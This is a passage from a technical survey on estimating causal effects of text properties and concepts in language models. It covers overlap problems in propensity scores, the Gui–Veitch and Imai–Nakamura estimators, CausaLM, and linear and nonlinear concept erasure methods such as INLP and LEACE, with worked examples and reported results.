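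Only the developer can change embeddings in a model with closed weights, so for such models Wang and colleagues intervene in the prompt instead. They replace each name with a placeholder, ask the model for two similar names, and state that the placeholder can be the original name or either of the similar ones. In the Microsoft example, GPT-3.5 then answered "visitor". On reading comprehension, the method beat the best alternative prompt by up to 20.5 points. On relation extraction, it lowered the memorization ratio by up to 17.6 points. This ratio is the share of answers that came from memory, among those that matched either memory or the given text.

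The prompt has to be worded carefully. Removing the list of possible names from the prompt reduced the memorization ratio to zero, but it also lowered the F1 score from 71.8 to 37.9. Putting Gates and Microsoft at the same position in their lists brought back much of the memorized answering, because the model could match them up again.

### Smiling faces and toxic comments

RepLIn, the training method in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, uses data that already includes interventions. Suppose A causes B. If an experimenter sets B at random, A and B become independent. A network's representations of them, F_A and F_B, may still be dependent because the network learned to infer one from the other. RepLIn measures this dependence with a normalised form of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. The criterion is a maximum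 mean discrepancy between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent.

Training adds this measure of dependence to the prediction loss, but only for the interventional examples, because A and B are related in the others. A representation containing no information would also be independent of everything, so a second added term favors representations that depend on their own variables. On artificial data with two variables, half of it interventional, RepLIn raised accuracy under intervention from 76.9% to 87.9%. IRM, which treats the interventional data as another environment, reached 78.2%.

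The researchers then used the same method on photographs of faces and on online comments. They made gender depend on whether the person was smiling, and toxicity depend on whether the comment had the identity label "female". In the interventional data, the two attributes were independent. The researchers achieved this by selecting existing examples with the required combinations of labels, without editing any faces or comments. This avoids the problem of changing one concept in a text, but it requires labels for both attributes and enough examples of every combination.

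The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training that also gave the interventional examples extra weight.

| Interventional share of training data | Faces, under intervention | Faces, observed | Comments, under intervention | Comments, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.9 | −5.4 | +0.8 | −2.0 |
| 30% | +1.8 | −4.8 | +0.5 | −1.6 |
| 10% | +1.9 | −2.9 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
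| 5% | +2.4 | −2.0 | −0.1 | −2.1 |

RepLIn helped more with faces than with comments, especially when interventional data were scarce. With comments, it brought a small gain when such data were plentiful and none when they made up 10% or less of the data. The paper's main measure, the relative drop in accuracy from observed to interventional data, makes the results on text look better than they are. At 10%, RepLIn reduces the drop on comments from 9.7% to 7.3%, but only because accuracy on observed data falls. Accuracy under intervention is 72.0% with or without RepLIn. Some loss of accuracy on observed data is expected when a model stops using a shortcut, but it is worth accepting only if accuracy improves where the shortcut fails.

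We cannot tell from these figures whether text itself caused the difference. In the observed comments, the two attributes always had the same value, whereas in the faces, gender depended on smiling only probabilistically. The experiments also used features already computed by other networks, ResNet-50 for the images and BERT for the comments. An insult and the person it targets often appear in the same sentence, and BERT may have combined them before RepLIn could keep them apart.

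## Estimating the effect of a text's properties: the missing comparison cases

Social scientists ask how a text's properties affect its readers, for example whether a polite complaint gets a faster reply than a rude one. The text is the treatment, and the outcome is what a reader does, not what a model predicts. The usual method, which comes from tabular data, compares treated and untreated cases that are otherwise alike. If "otherwise alike" means having the same text, no rude complaint can be matched to a polite one.

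### A table of complaints

Suppose a bank has recorded the product, the politeness and the speed of reply for each of 200 complaints. In this example, complaints about mortgages are more polite and also take longer to resolve.

| Product | Polite complaints | Answered on time | Impolite complaints | Answered on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mortgage | 80 | 60% | 20 | 50% |
| bank account | 20 | 90% | 80 | 80% |

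Overall, the bank answers 66% of polite complaints on time and 74% of impolite ones, so politeness seems to lower the on-time rate by 8 percentage points. Within each product, however, the rate is 10 points higher for polite complaints. Backdoor adjustment averages the two within-product differences, weighting each product by its share of complaints, and gives an estimated effect of +10 points.

A unit's propensity score is the probability that it receives the treatment, given its covariates. Here it is 0.8 for mortgage complaints and 0.2 for bank account complaints. The positivity assumption, also called overlap, is that every propensity score lies strictly between 0 and 1, as both do here.

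The product is unlikely to be the only confounder. Customers who explain their problem clearly may also be more polite, and a clear explanation is easier to answer. The bank has no column for clarity, but the text contains it, so one might adjust for the text x itself:

effect = Σₓ p(x) [E(Y | polite, x) − E(Y | impolite, x)]

But a complaint's text determines whether it is polite, just as the words "rude waiter" determined the quality of the service. For "Would you kindly correct my balance? Thank you", the propensity score is 1, and no impolite complaint has the same words, so the formula is undefined.

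The problem is milder when the treatment lies outside the text, such as a drug that a doctor prescribes after writing a note. The true propensity score can then be well away from 0 and 1. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) shows that estimated scores can still be extreme if the model uses the whole text, including tokens unrelated to the confounding, and proposes selecting a small set of tokens instead.

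### Deleting words and summarising texts

Deleting the polite words from a text can leave some of its politeness in place. Without "kindly" and "thank you", the example still reads "Would you correct my balance?", which is more polite than "Correct my balance", and a good classifier would detect the difference.

Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, prove how little overlap such a classifier leaves. If the best possible classifier can predict the treatment from a representation with error rate R, the share of documents with propensity scores between α and 1 − α is at most

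R / α

If a classifier has error rate R, at most a share R/α of documents can have scores between α and 1 − α. The classifier errs with probability at least α on each of these documents, so a larger share would push its error rate above R. With an error rate of 1%, at most 10% of documents can have scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

They also prove that deletion preserves overlap if a known word list defines the treatment and the remaining text reveals nothing about the treatment beyond what the confounders reveal. They tested this on simulated documents with a topic model, which ignores word order and describes each document by its mix of topics. Deletion reduced the share of documents with scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 from 99.98% to 1.7%. It also reduced the bias of one common estimator from 0.090 to 0.009, when the true effect was 0.5. To use deletion for a property such as politeness, the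 analyst would have to find all the cues that define it, including turns of phrase.

Replacing the listed words with blanks preserves the word order but can reveal the treatment. If polite complaints contain one listed word and rude ones contain none, only the polite complaints will have a blank.

Erasing everything that predicts politeness would also erase confounders, because they predict it too. In the bank's table, a representation without any information about politeness could not contain the product, and the estimate would return to −8 points. Neubrander and colleagues saw this happen when they applied LEACE, a method that removes all linear traces of a concept from a representation. The bias was 0.110, the same as with no adjustment.

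Another option is to replace each text with a low-dimensional summary. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, call the function that produces this summary a codebook function. Many texts share the same value, such as "mortgage", so polite and impolite texts with that value can again be compared. But this adjusts only for what the codebook function measures, and an automatic classifier will make errors in measuring it. Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018), in *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, address these errors with statistical methods for missing data and measurement error.

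Even small classification errors can distort the estimated effect. Suppose a classifier assigns the wrong product to 10% of the complaints in each cell of the bank's table. Of those it labels "mortgage", 74 are polite, including 2 that are actually about bank accounts, and 26 are impolite, including 8 about bank accounts. The on-time rates are then 60.8% for the polite complaints and 59.2% for the impolite ones, a difference of 1.6 points. The difference is the same for the other label, so the estimated effect drops from 10 points to 1.6.

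### Adjusting for two predictions

A good summary of the text would keep the confounders and discard whatever reflects only the treatment. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, build such a summary from predictions of the outcome. In their causal model, one part of the text reflects only the treatment, a second reflects only the text's other properties, and a third reflects both together. In a complaint, "thank you" might belong to the first part, the account details to the second, and a tactful description of the bank's mistake to the third. They estimate the effect of politeness through the first part, with the other two held fixed, and average it over the polite texts. Overlap therefore has to hold only given the second and third parts.

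Nobody has to locate the parts. Let Q(1, x) be the expected outcome for text x if the complaint is polite, and Q(0, x) the expected outcome if it is impolite. Gui and Veitch prove that it is enough to adjust for this pair:

η(x) = (Q(0, x), Q(1, x))

If product were the only confounder in the bank's data, every mortgage complaint would have the pair (0.5, 0.6) and every bank account complaint the pair (0.8, 0.9). The pair would show which product a complaint is about, but not whether the complaint is polite.

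To estimate the pair, they train DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with one output for each prediction. They then estimate the propensity score g from the two predictions alone. If n₁ is the number of polite complaints, the estimated effect is

(1/n₁) [ Σ (Y − Q₀) over polite texts − Σ (g / (1 − g)) (Y − Q₀) over impolite texts ]

The first sum compares each polite complaint's actual outcome with its predicted outcome had it been impolite. Because these predictions may be systematically wrong, the second sum measures their errors on impolite complaints, where the true outcome is known. It gives the most weight to impolite complaints that resemble polite ones. An impolite mortgage complaint gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the 20 impolite ones together count as much as the 80 polite ones. At g = 0.99 the weight would be 99, and a single complaint could dominate the estimate.

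This correction makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in the outcome model, because the estimate's error depends on the product of the errors in Q and g. For valid confidence intervals, the error in Q must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), whereas simply averaging Q₁ − Q₀ requires a rate of n^(−1/2). With 10,000 texts, these rates correspond to errors of 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

The method also assumes that the text contains all common causes of the treatment and the outcome, and that readers perceive exactly the politeness the writer intended. A less obvious assumption is that the network relies on content that polite and impolite complaints share. This is necessary because the network learns Q(0, x) only from impolite complaints but has to apply it to polite ones.

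Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music. They simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true effect, which was either 1 or 0. Averaging Q₁ − Q₀ gave biases of 0.08 to 0.56, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in at most 2% of runs. With the correction, the bias was between 0.002 and 0.114, and the intervals contained the true effect in 57–87% of runs. They attribute the remaining shortfall from 95% to errors in Q.

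They then analysed whether complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau got a response within 15 days. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get one, but after adjustment, politeness raised the probability by an estimated 20 points, with a confidence interval from 17 to 23.

### How the treatment gets back in

Unless the network learns the two predictions well, they contain information about the treatment. Neubrander and colleagues applied the estimator to Amazon reviews of health products, using a word list to define positive and negative sentiment. In the median run, only 2–6% of the texts had propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9. DistilBERT had evidently encoded the sentiment words, and the predictions contained that information.

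The network's third output, which predicts the treatment, may be part of the cause. Gui and Veitch added it to stop the network from discarding confounders, but it also rewards the network for recognising the treatment directly. Neubrander and her co-authors keep such an output but hide the listed words during training and penalise propensity scores outside the range. These changes brought 87–98% of the texts into the range, and their estimates had the lowest mean squared error in three of four settings.

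On the financial complaints, the treatment was hedging instead of politeness, and its estimated effect was −0.6 points, with an interval from −3.5 to 2.3. The two-prediction estimator also gave results near zero. These results don't contradict the 20-point estimate for politeness, because the treatment and the sample were different.

*CausalSent* (2025), which estimates causal effects in IMDB reviews, lists violations of the overlap assumption as its main limitation. It adds that overlap can't be measured once BERT has processed the text, because the treatment and the confounders do not occupy separate dimensions.

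### Texts written by a language model

Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, propose an experiment in which a language model writes the texts. For example, it writes biographies of political candidates, and randomly chosen respondents rate them from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The treatment is whether the biography mentions a military background. The method also works on texts that people wrote, because the model can repeat existing biographies word for word.

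Text generated by a language model can still be confounded. A biography with a military background may also mention less education, because the two go together in the model's training texts. But the researchers can access the internal representation R from which the model produced the text. They make the model choose its tokens deterministically, so R determines the text and must contain all the confounding features.

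For the same reason, R also fixes the treatment, and adjusting for it directly would violate overlap. The method therefore trains a network to compress R into a deconfounder f(R), from which it predicts the ratings with and without a military background, μ₁ and μ₀. Unlike the network of Gui and Veitch, this one has no output that predicts the treatment. Only afterwards does a separate model estimate the propensity score π from f(R). The estimated effect is the average over all biographies of

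μ₁ − μ₀ + T (Y − μ₁) / π − (1 − T) (Y − μ₀) / (1 − π)

where T is 1 for biographies with a military background and 0 for the rest. As before, the last two terms correct errors in the predictions. Suppose a candidate with a military background gets a rating of 70, and the network predicted 66 with that background and 60 without it. If π = 0.5, this biography contributes 6 + 4/0.5 = 14 to the average. If π = 0.01, it contributes 406, on a scale that ends at 100.

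### Separability

The method assumes what Imai and Nakamura call separability. This means that the treatment is not a function of the confounding features, and that those features do not change when the treatment does. Imai and Nakamura prove that separability implies overlap.

In one of their examples, the treatment is a male pronoun and the confounder is whether the sentence mentions a lawyer or doctor. These are separable because "He is a lawyer" can become "She is a lawyer" without affecting the confounder. In another, the treatment is the title "Mr." and the confounder is a male pronoun. These are not separable, because changing "Mrs. Park loves her children" to "Mr. Park loves his children" changes the pronoun along with the title. The restaurant review had a similar problem, since replacing "rude" with "friendly" also required changing "but" to "and". If "but" itself influences readers,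 service and conjunction are not separable.

In a simulation with 4,000 generated biographies, the researchers first used a military background as the treatment, which was separable from the confounders. They then used a topic that shared many of its keywords with a confounding topic. These are the results with moderate confounding, where the true effect was between 10 and 20:

| Method | Bias, separable | Intervals containing the true effect | Bias, not separable | Intervals containing the true effect |
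|---|---|---|---|---|
| no adjustment | 7.95 | 0% | 4.39 | 0% |
| two predictions from BERT | 2.09 | 92% | 12.1 | 6% |
| deconfounder, new texts | −1.07 | 95% | 6.70 | 0% |
| deconfounder, repeated texts | −1.05 | 93% | 5.90 | 0% |

When separability failed, adjusting with the deconfounder was worse than not adjusting. Many propensity scores were close to zero, which was a partial sign of the failure. A more direct check is to have a person or a language model change only the treatment in each text and see whether the estimate stays the same. This requires showing the new texts to respondents, and it brings back all the problems of rewriting.

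### Candidates and protesters

Imai and Nakamura also applied the method to 5,291 ratings from an earlier experiment by Fong and Grimmer on Wikipedia biographies. They had Llama 3, Meta's open-weight language model, repeat each biography. They estimated that a military background raised the rating by 4.9 points, with an interval from 1.9 to 8.6. The two-prediction estimator gave 45.7 points, which is hard to believe on a 100-point scale. All its propensity scores were below 0.01 or above 0.99, so extreme weights are a likely reason.

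Nobody knows the true effect of a military background, but a second application, in the paper's June 2026 version, has a better benchmark. Fong and Grimmer had asked whether the US government should support the Hong Kong protesters, after showing people texts about the protests. They had assembled these texts from randomly chosen passages, so ordinary regression should come close to the true effect of describing American commitments to Hong Kong. In the first wave, regression gave 5.2 points, the deconfounder 6.2 and the two-prediction estimator 24.4. In the second, the estimates were 2.7, 2.0 and 2.8, so the two-prediction estimator, the older method, was closer to regression than the deconfounder was.

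These experiments treat the military background as a fact about the text, but a respondent may overlook a passing mention of the army. Imai and Nakamura therefore extend the method to perceived treatments by dividing the effect on the rating by the effect on perception. If the mention raises ratings by 4 points and raises the share of respondents who notice a military background by 0.8, then noticing it raises ratings by 4/0.8 = 5 points among people who notice it only because of the mention. This assumes that the mention does not influence people who overlook it.

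### What the internal representation adds

R is guaranteed to contain all the confounding features because the text can be reproduced from it, but the text itself also contains them, since it is all that respondents see. The researchers also don't use all of R. For Llama 3, R has 4,096 numbers for every token, and they keep only those for the last token, to which the guarantee does not strictly apply. The benefit of using R must therefore be that these numbers make the relevant features easier to learn from a few thousand ratings.

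A follow-up by Imai and Nakamura (2025, revised in August 2026), *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, supports this reading. It studies posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. Here the text is the confounder, and the treatment is whether censors removed the post. An earlier study had matched censored posts with similar uncensored ones, which left 879 posts. Imai and Nakamura use all 75,324 and find that users post less after censorship and are much more likely to have later posts censored. The quality of the text representation mattered more than whether the model had generated the text. Results were broadly similar when the researchers replaced the internal representations with embeddings from Qwen3, an embedding model that had not generated the posts. With an older model, Sentence-BERT, censorship appeared to make later censorship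 less likely.

The same paper applies the method to photographs of protests. People judge night-time scenes to be more violent, partly because these more often show fire, smoke and police. Someone could change night to day in a photograph without changing those things, so the effect of darkness itself should be small. Adjusting for the internal representation of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, cut the estimated effect by more than half. The estimate was much larger with the same network applied to the 786,432 raw pixel values, so pixels are also poor covariates, although they are easy to edit.

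## Changing the representation instead of the text: CausaLM

We can ask how a property of a text affects a classifier's output, just as Imai and Nakamura asked how a military background affects voters' ratings. The question is easier to answer for a classifier in one respect, because anyone with access to it can run it again on a changed input, but making that input is difficult.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined this kind of effect for images. Their example is a bicycle detector trained on street photographs in which cars and bicycles usually appear together. Its scores will be higher for pictures with cars even if it ignores cars completely. The causal concept effect is the average change in the output when someone adds the concept to every picture instead of removing it from every picture:

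CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is the image, f(I) is the classifier's output, and C is 1 if the image contains the concept. Without the two do-operators, the formula gives the correlational difference, which would make it wrongly appear that the cars affect the output.

### Pairs of pictures from a generator

Goyal and colleagues trained a conditional variational autoencoder to carry out do(C = 1) on photographs. Its encoder compresses an image into a short vector z, and its decoder turns z back into an image, given labels for the class and the concept. If the decoder receives the same z and class label twice, once with C = 1 and once with C = 0, it should produce two pictures that differ only in the concept. The decoder produces the whole picture at once, unlike the generators that recombine shapes and textures.

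They tested it on pictures of a single bar, where the class was the bar's orientation and the concept was its colour. When 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical bars were red, the true effect, measured by recolouring the bars directly, was 0.58. The decoder's pairs gave an estimate of 0.59, and the correlational difference was 1.00. When the shares were 60% and 40%, the classifier ignored colour, so the true effect was 0.00. The decoder's estimate was 0.02, and the correlational difference was 0.21.

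A second version of the method starts from an existing image. The encoder infers its z, and the decoder redraws it with the concept flipped. For the strongly correlated bars, this version gave an estimated effect of 0.30, about half the true effect. It again gave about half the true effect on photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted into them when the correlation was strongest, while the decoder's own pairs came close to the true effect.

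The generator learns from the same correlated data as the classifier, so it may add cars whenever someone asks for bicycles. As a partial check, Goyal and colleagues attached a random label to each picture, which should have no effect, and estimated its effect at 0.003.

Two of these researchers, Feder and Shalit, then adapted the idea to text in *CausaLM*. They and their co-authors rejected both human editing and text generators as ways of producing counterfactual texts. Human editors were slow and expensive, and some edits, such as rewriting a clinical note in another doctor's style, are hard even for people. Text generators could seldom produce realistic text with a chosen concept. Explaining a prediction for one text also requires changing the concept while preserving everything else, which Feder and colleagues considered harder than generating a new pair of texts. The bars suggest that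 this is true of images too. Language models have since weakened the objection about cost.

### How CausaLM works

Suppose a classifier labels the mood in sentences such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", and we want to know how much its answers depend on gender.

The analyst first draws a causal graph of the concepts that generate the sentences, here gender, race, emotion and place. Gender is the treated concept, whose effect the analyst wants to estimate. Race is a control concept, which the model should retain even though it may be correlated with gender. If most of the women in the data had African-American names, removing information about gender from the model without this control might remove information about race too, and the estimate would then combine both effects.

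The next step produces a version of BERT that has forgotten gender. BERT originally learned to predict hidden words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. CausaLM continues this training on the classifier's own texts and attaches two small classifiers, called heads, to the encoder. One head predicts race and the other gender. The encoder minimises

L = L_words + L_sentences + L_race − λ L_gender

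where each L is an average loss and λ sets the strength of the forgetting. The minus sign applies only to the encoder, because the gender head itself tries to make L_gender small.

Gradient reversal lets ordinary training do both at once. A layer between the encoder and the gender head passes vectors forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. If increasing some coordinate would help the head recognise women, the encoder decreases it. Making the head wrong every time would not remove gender from the vectors, because they would still contain it with the sign reversed, and the head would soon learn to reverse it back. Training therefore settles only when the head can do no better than guess.

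Other concepts need different heads. For adjectives, the training procedure hides all the adjectives in a text and an equal number of other words, and the head predicts which of the hidden words were adjectives. The control head identifies the part of speech of the remaining words, so that the encoder retains grammatical information.

Finally, the analyst trains two mood classifiers, one on the original BERT and one on the version that has forgotten gender, and gives both the same unaltered sentences. If pₗ(x) and p′ₗ(x) are the probabilities that they assign to mood l, the estimated effect over n sentences is

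TReATE = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₗ |pₗ(xᵢ) − p′ₗ(xᵢ)|

TReATE stands for textual representation-based average treatment effect. If the first classifier gives a sentence probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the absolute differences sum to 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2.

### Results for adjectives, gender and race

To compare the estimates with true effects, Feder and colleagues built datasets with counterfactual texts. They generated 33,738 sentences about moods from 42 templates, so a program could replace Sara with Dan and "she" with "he", or Sara with Nia, from the list of African-American names. For adjectives, they had a program delete every adjective from real reviews and measured the effect on a sentiment classifier. The true effect is the average change in the original classifier's probabilities between the two versions of each text.

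Each dataset came in three versions, with the concept increasingly correlated with the label. The correlations were 0.06, 0.40 and 0.76 for adjectives, and about 0, 0.07 and 0.24 for gender and race. The last column of the table gives the estimates from iterative nullspace projection, a simpler method that deletes a concept from finished vectors without retraining the encoder.

| Concept and correlation with the label | True effect | CausaLM | Correlational difference | Nullspace projection |
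|---|---|---|---|---|
| adjectives, weak | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.01 | – |
| adjectives, medium | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | – |
| adjectives, strong | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| gender, weak | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.313 |
| gender, medium | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| gender, strong | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| race, weak | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.08 | 0.591 |
| race, medium | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
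| race, strong | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.19 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates are all within 0.04 of the true effects. Nullspace projection overestimates every effect it was tried on, by as much as 0.594 for race.

Feder and colleagues also checked what information the altered BERT had lost. New classifiers trained on its representations could recognise gender and adjectives only slightly better than chance, and race and topic somewhat more easily. Accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. These checks do not need counterfactual texts, so they can also be run on ordinary data.

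CausaLM used such data to study topics, since changing the topic of a review would mean rewriting all of it. When the correlation was strong, the estimated effect of a topic typical of book reviews was 0.656 on book reviews and between 0.137 and 0.181 on reviews of films and other products. This is the expected pattern, although nobody knows the true values.

The altered representations also made classifiers more robust. Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on the strongly correlated data and tested them on the weakly correlated data. Forgetting gender raised accuracy from 92.4% to 97.1%, and forgetting adjectives raised it from 75.0% to 79.3%. Forgetting topics produced the largest improvement, from 58.4% to 74.2%.

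### Two classifiers instead of one

CausaLM estimates how one classifier uses a concept by training a second classifier without that concept. The second classifier may learn to rely more on other clues as a result, and the estimate includes this change too. But someone auditing a classifier already in use wants to know how that same classifier would respond to a different text.

Even if both classifiers ignored race, their probabilities would differ slightly, because training depends on random choices and on the details of the representation. Suppose one classifier gives a sentence a 0.80 probability of joy, and the other gives it 0.82 and a probability of fear that is 0.02 lower. The two differences add 0.04 to the sum that TReATE averages, although race had no effect. Because the formula uses absolute values, such differences cannot cancel across sentences. The true effects don't have this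 problem, because they come from applying one classifier to two texts.

The table fits this explanation. All five gender and race estimates with a true effect of 0.21 or less are too high. For race with weak correlation, CausaLM gives 0.046, more than three times the true effect of 0.014. When the true effect nearly doubles to 0.027, the estimate falls to 0.040, so the method ranks these two small effects in the wrong order. The confidence interval for the first estimate, 0.038 to 0.054, excludes the true value because it accounts for variation between sentences but not between training runs.

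One could measure this error by giving BERT the same extra training without the forgetting and comparing the resulting classifier with the original. Feder and colleagues define this comparison but do not include it in their results tables. They do report that using the further-trained BERT as the starting point, instead of the original, gave very similar estimates, so the extra training alone is unlikely to explain the errors.

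### What counts as the true effect

The close agreement for adjectives depends on accepting deletion as the counterfactual. Deletion works for one of Feder and colleagues' examples, "It's a lovely table", which becomes "It's a table". In the restaurant review, it leaves "Lobster and decor, but waiter", which no reviewer would write. Part of the measured effect may therefore be the classifier's response to broken sentences. Feder and colleagues hoped deletion would usually leave the grammar intact, but acknowledged that it sometimes would not.

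For gender and race, the true effects come from replacing one value with another, whereas CausaLM can only remove a concept. Feder and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it makes the good agreement harder to interpret. Suppose the classifier gives a sentence a 0.60 probability of joy with a woman's name, 0.50 with a man's, and 0.55 when it has no information about gender. Changing the name moves the probability by 0.10, but removing gender moves it by only 0.05. Whenever the prediction without gender lies between the predictions for the two names, perfect removal would give half the effect of replacement, averaged over the two names. CausaLM's estimates are about as large as the replacement effects or larger, so some other difference between the two classifiers probably accounts for the excess. Human-edited reviews such as those in CEBaB, on which researchers later tested CausaLM,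 avoid the broken sentences and provide real replacements.

The analyst must also choose the concepts and the causal graph in advance. The checks can show that the altered BERT still encodes race, but they can't detect the loss of a confounder that nobody listed. Some graphs make the intervention impossible. In a clinical example from Feder and colleagues, a patient's depression leads to a doctor's recommendation, which then affects the note. If several conditions lead to the recommendation, removing depression from the representation also changes its information about the recommendation, so the estimate combines the direct and indirect effects. If depression is the only cause, we cannot know what the doctor would have recommended without it, so the method can't estimate either effect.

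### Deleting a direction

Adversarial training takes time for every new concept and doesn't always remove the concept. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work showing that a protected attribute can seem to be gone when another classifier of the same kind as the one used in training can still recover it. The paper proposes an alternative, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which is the method in the last column of the table.

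The method trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the encoder's output vectors. If w is the classifier's weight vector, the method removes the component of each vector x along w, much as the language-axis experiment did with its direction d:

x′ = x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] w

Now w · x′ = 0 for every text, so this classifier gives them all the same score. For example, if w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), then w · x = 10 and w · w = 25, so x′ = (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). A new classifier may still predict the concept from a different direction, so the method repeats the procedure until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common value. The concept is then called linearly guarded.

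In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment with word embeddings, a linear classifier initially distinguished words associated with men from words associated with women with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of their method, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a neural network with a single hidden layer still reached 85.0%. They state that the method doesn't protect attributes from non-linear classifiers, although the accuracy of one type they tried also fell to chance.

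They also used BERT to predict people's professions from short biographies. They trained 300 classifiers to remove gender from vectors of 768 numbers. Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and a measure of the difference in accuracy between men and women fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

Removing that many directions can erase much besides the concept, which helps explain the overestimates in the CausaLM comparison. Feder and colleagues attribute them to the lack of control concepts. They also gave INLP a different classifier, logistic regression on a single summary vector, while the original classifier used the vectors of all the tokens. Some of the measured effect may come from the difference between these classifiers. For race, the INLP estimate rises only from 0.591 to 0.650 while the true effect rises from 0.014 to 0.345, so most of the estimate evidently comes from something other than the true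 effect. These figures therefore don't measure how well nullspace projection would do in a fair comparison.

### One projection is enough

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, based on the average vectors of the two groups, guards gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbs other relations between words less. *LEACE* (2023) explains why averages are enough. It proves that a concept is linearly guarded exactly when every group of texts has the same mean vector, or equivalently, when every coordinate has zero covariance with the concept.

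A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's mean. If the loss is convex, as the usual training losses are, the predictor would do at least as well if every text in the group were represented by that mean. When all the groups have the same mean, every text would then get the same prediction, so no linear predictor can do better than the best constant guess.

LEACE equalises the means with the smallest possible change to the vectors, measured by mean squared distance. Its formula is

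r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors. The matrix W whitens the data, which means that it rescales them to have variance 1 in every direction. P then picks out the part that varies with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Subtracting the result from x removes that part. For a concept with two values, where δ is the difference between the group means and Σ the covariance matrix, the formula reduces to

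r(x) = x − δ [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

as long as Σ has an inverse. Every vector moves parallel to the line joining the two means, so the method removes only one direction.

An invented example with two coordinates shows how this differs from INLP. Suppose half the texts are about women and half about men. The first coordinate averages 1 for women and −1 for men, while the second averages 0 for both. Each has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1.

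A least-squares classifier weights the coordinates in the ratio 2 to −1, because the second coordinate helps it subtract noise from the first. After INLP removes this direction, the group means are (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4). They still differ, so a second round has to remove the only direction left, leaving nothing of the data.

LEACE instead changes (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂), replacing the first coordinate with the best linear guess based on the second. Both groups now have mean (0, 0). The average squared change is 1.5, compared with 2 for setting the first coordinate to zero.

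### What a linear guarantee leaves open

Even when two groups have equal means, a network can recover the concept by combining coordinates. Suppose texts about women have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, and texts about men have (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally often. Both groups have mean (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every text about women and −1 for every text about men, and a later layer could compute it. *LEACE* argues that linear erasure may still be enough in practice because networks seem to encode many features along linear directions. It also introduces concept scrubbing, which applies the erasure at every layer in turn so that later layers are less likely to recover the concept.

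Even for linear readers, the guarantee concerns the average loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still tend to rank one group above the other after their means have become equal. Suppose 90% of women score 1 and 10% score −9, while 90% of men score −1 and 10% score 9. Both groups average 0, but a random woman scores higher than a random man 81% of the time.

The guarantee also covers the dataset as a whole and may fail within a part of it. Suppose a coordinate averages 1 for female nurses and −1 for male nurses, and the reverse for surgeons. The two genders can then have equal means overall, while the coordinate still reveals gender within each profession. To reduce this problem, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* likewise distinguishes guarding a concept globally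 from guarding it within each class of the task.

For causal estimates, erasing too much is as harmful as erasing too little. The estimated effect may be too small if later layers can still recover the concept, and it includes the effects of correlated concepts if the edit removes those too. SPLINCE, a newer linear method, addresses part of this problem. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as removing the covariance with the concept while preserving the covariance with the task label. This resembles CausaLM's control concepts, but SPLINCE preserves only a linear relation to the label and can't succeed if the two covariances point in the same direction.

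Other work tries to remove information about the concept that non-linear models can use. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear classifiers with neural networks and uses their gradients to decide how to move each vector. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects the vectors into fewer dimensions and trains the projection to match the groups' whole distributions, instead of only their means. In some settings, new classifiers then predicted the concept with nearly random accuracy. Keeping fewer dimensions made the concept steadily harder to recover, but it also leaves less room for other information.

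*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) measures how much useful information survives as erasure proceeds. It finds that non-linear classifiers can still recover concepts after existing methods are applied, and that its own method preserves more useful information in representations from more capable models, where concepts are better separated. Failure to recover a concept doesn't prove that it is gone, because a better classifier might still find it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) therefore proves conditions under which an autoencoder removes a concept completely, even against non-linear classifiers. These conditions apply to the whole population of texts, but an analyst has only a sample.

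## Testing concept-effect estimates against counterfactual texts: CEBaB and LIBERTy

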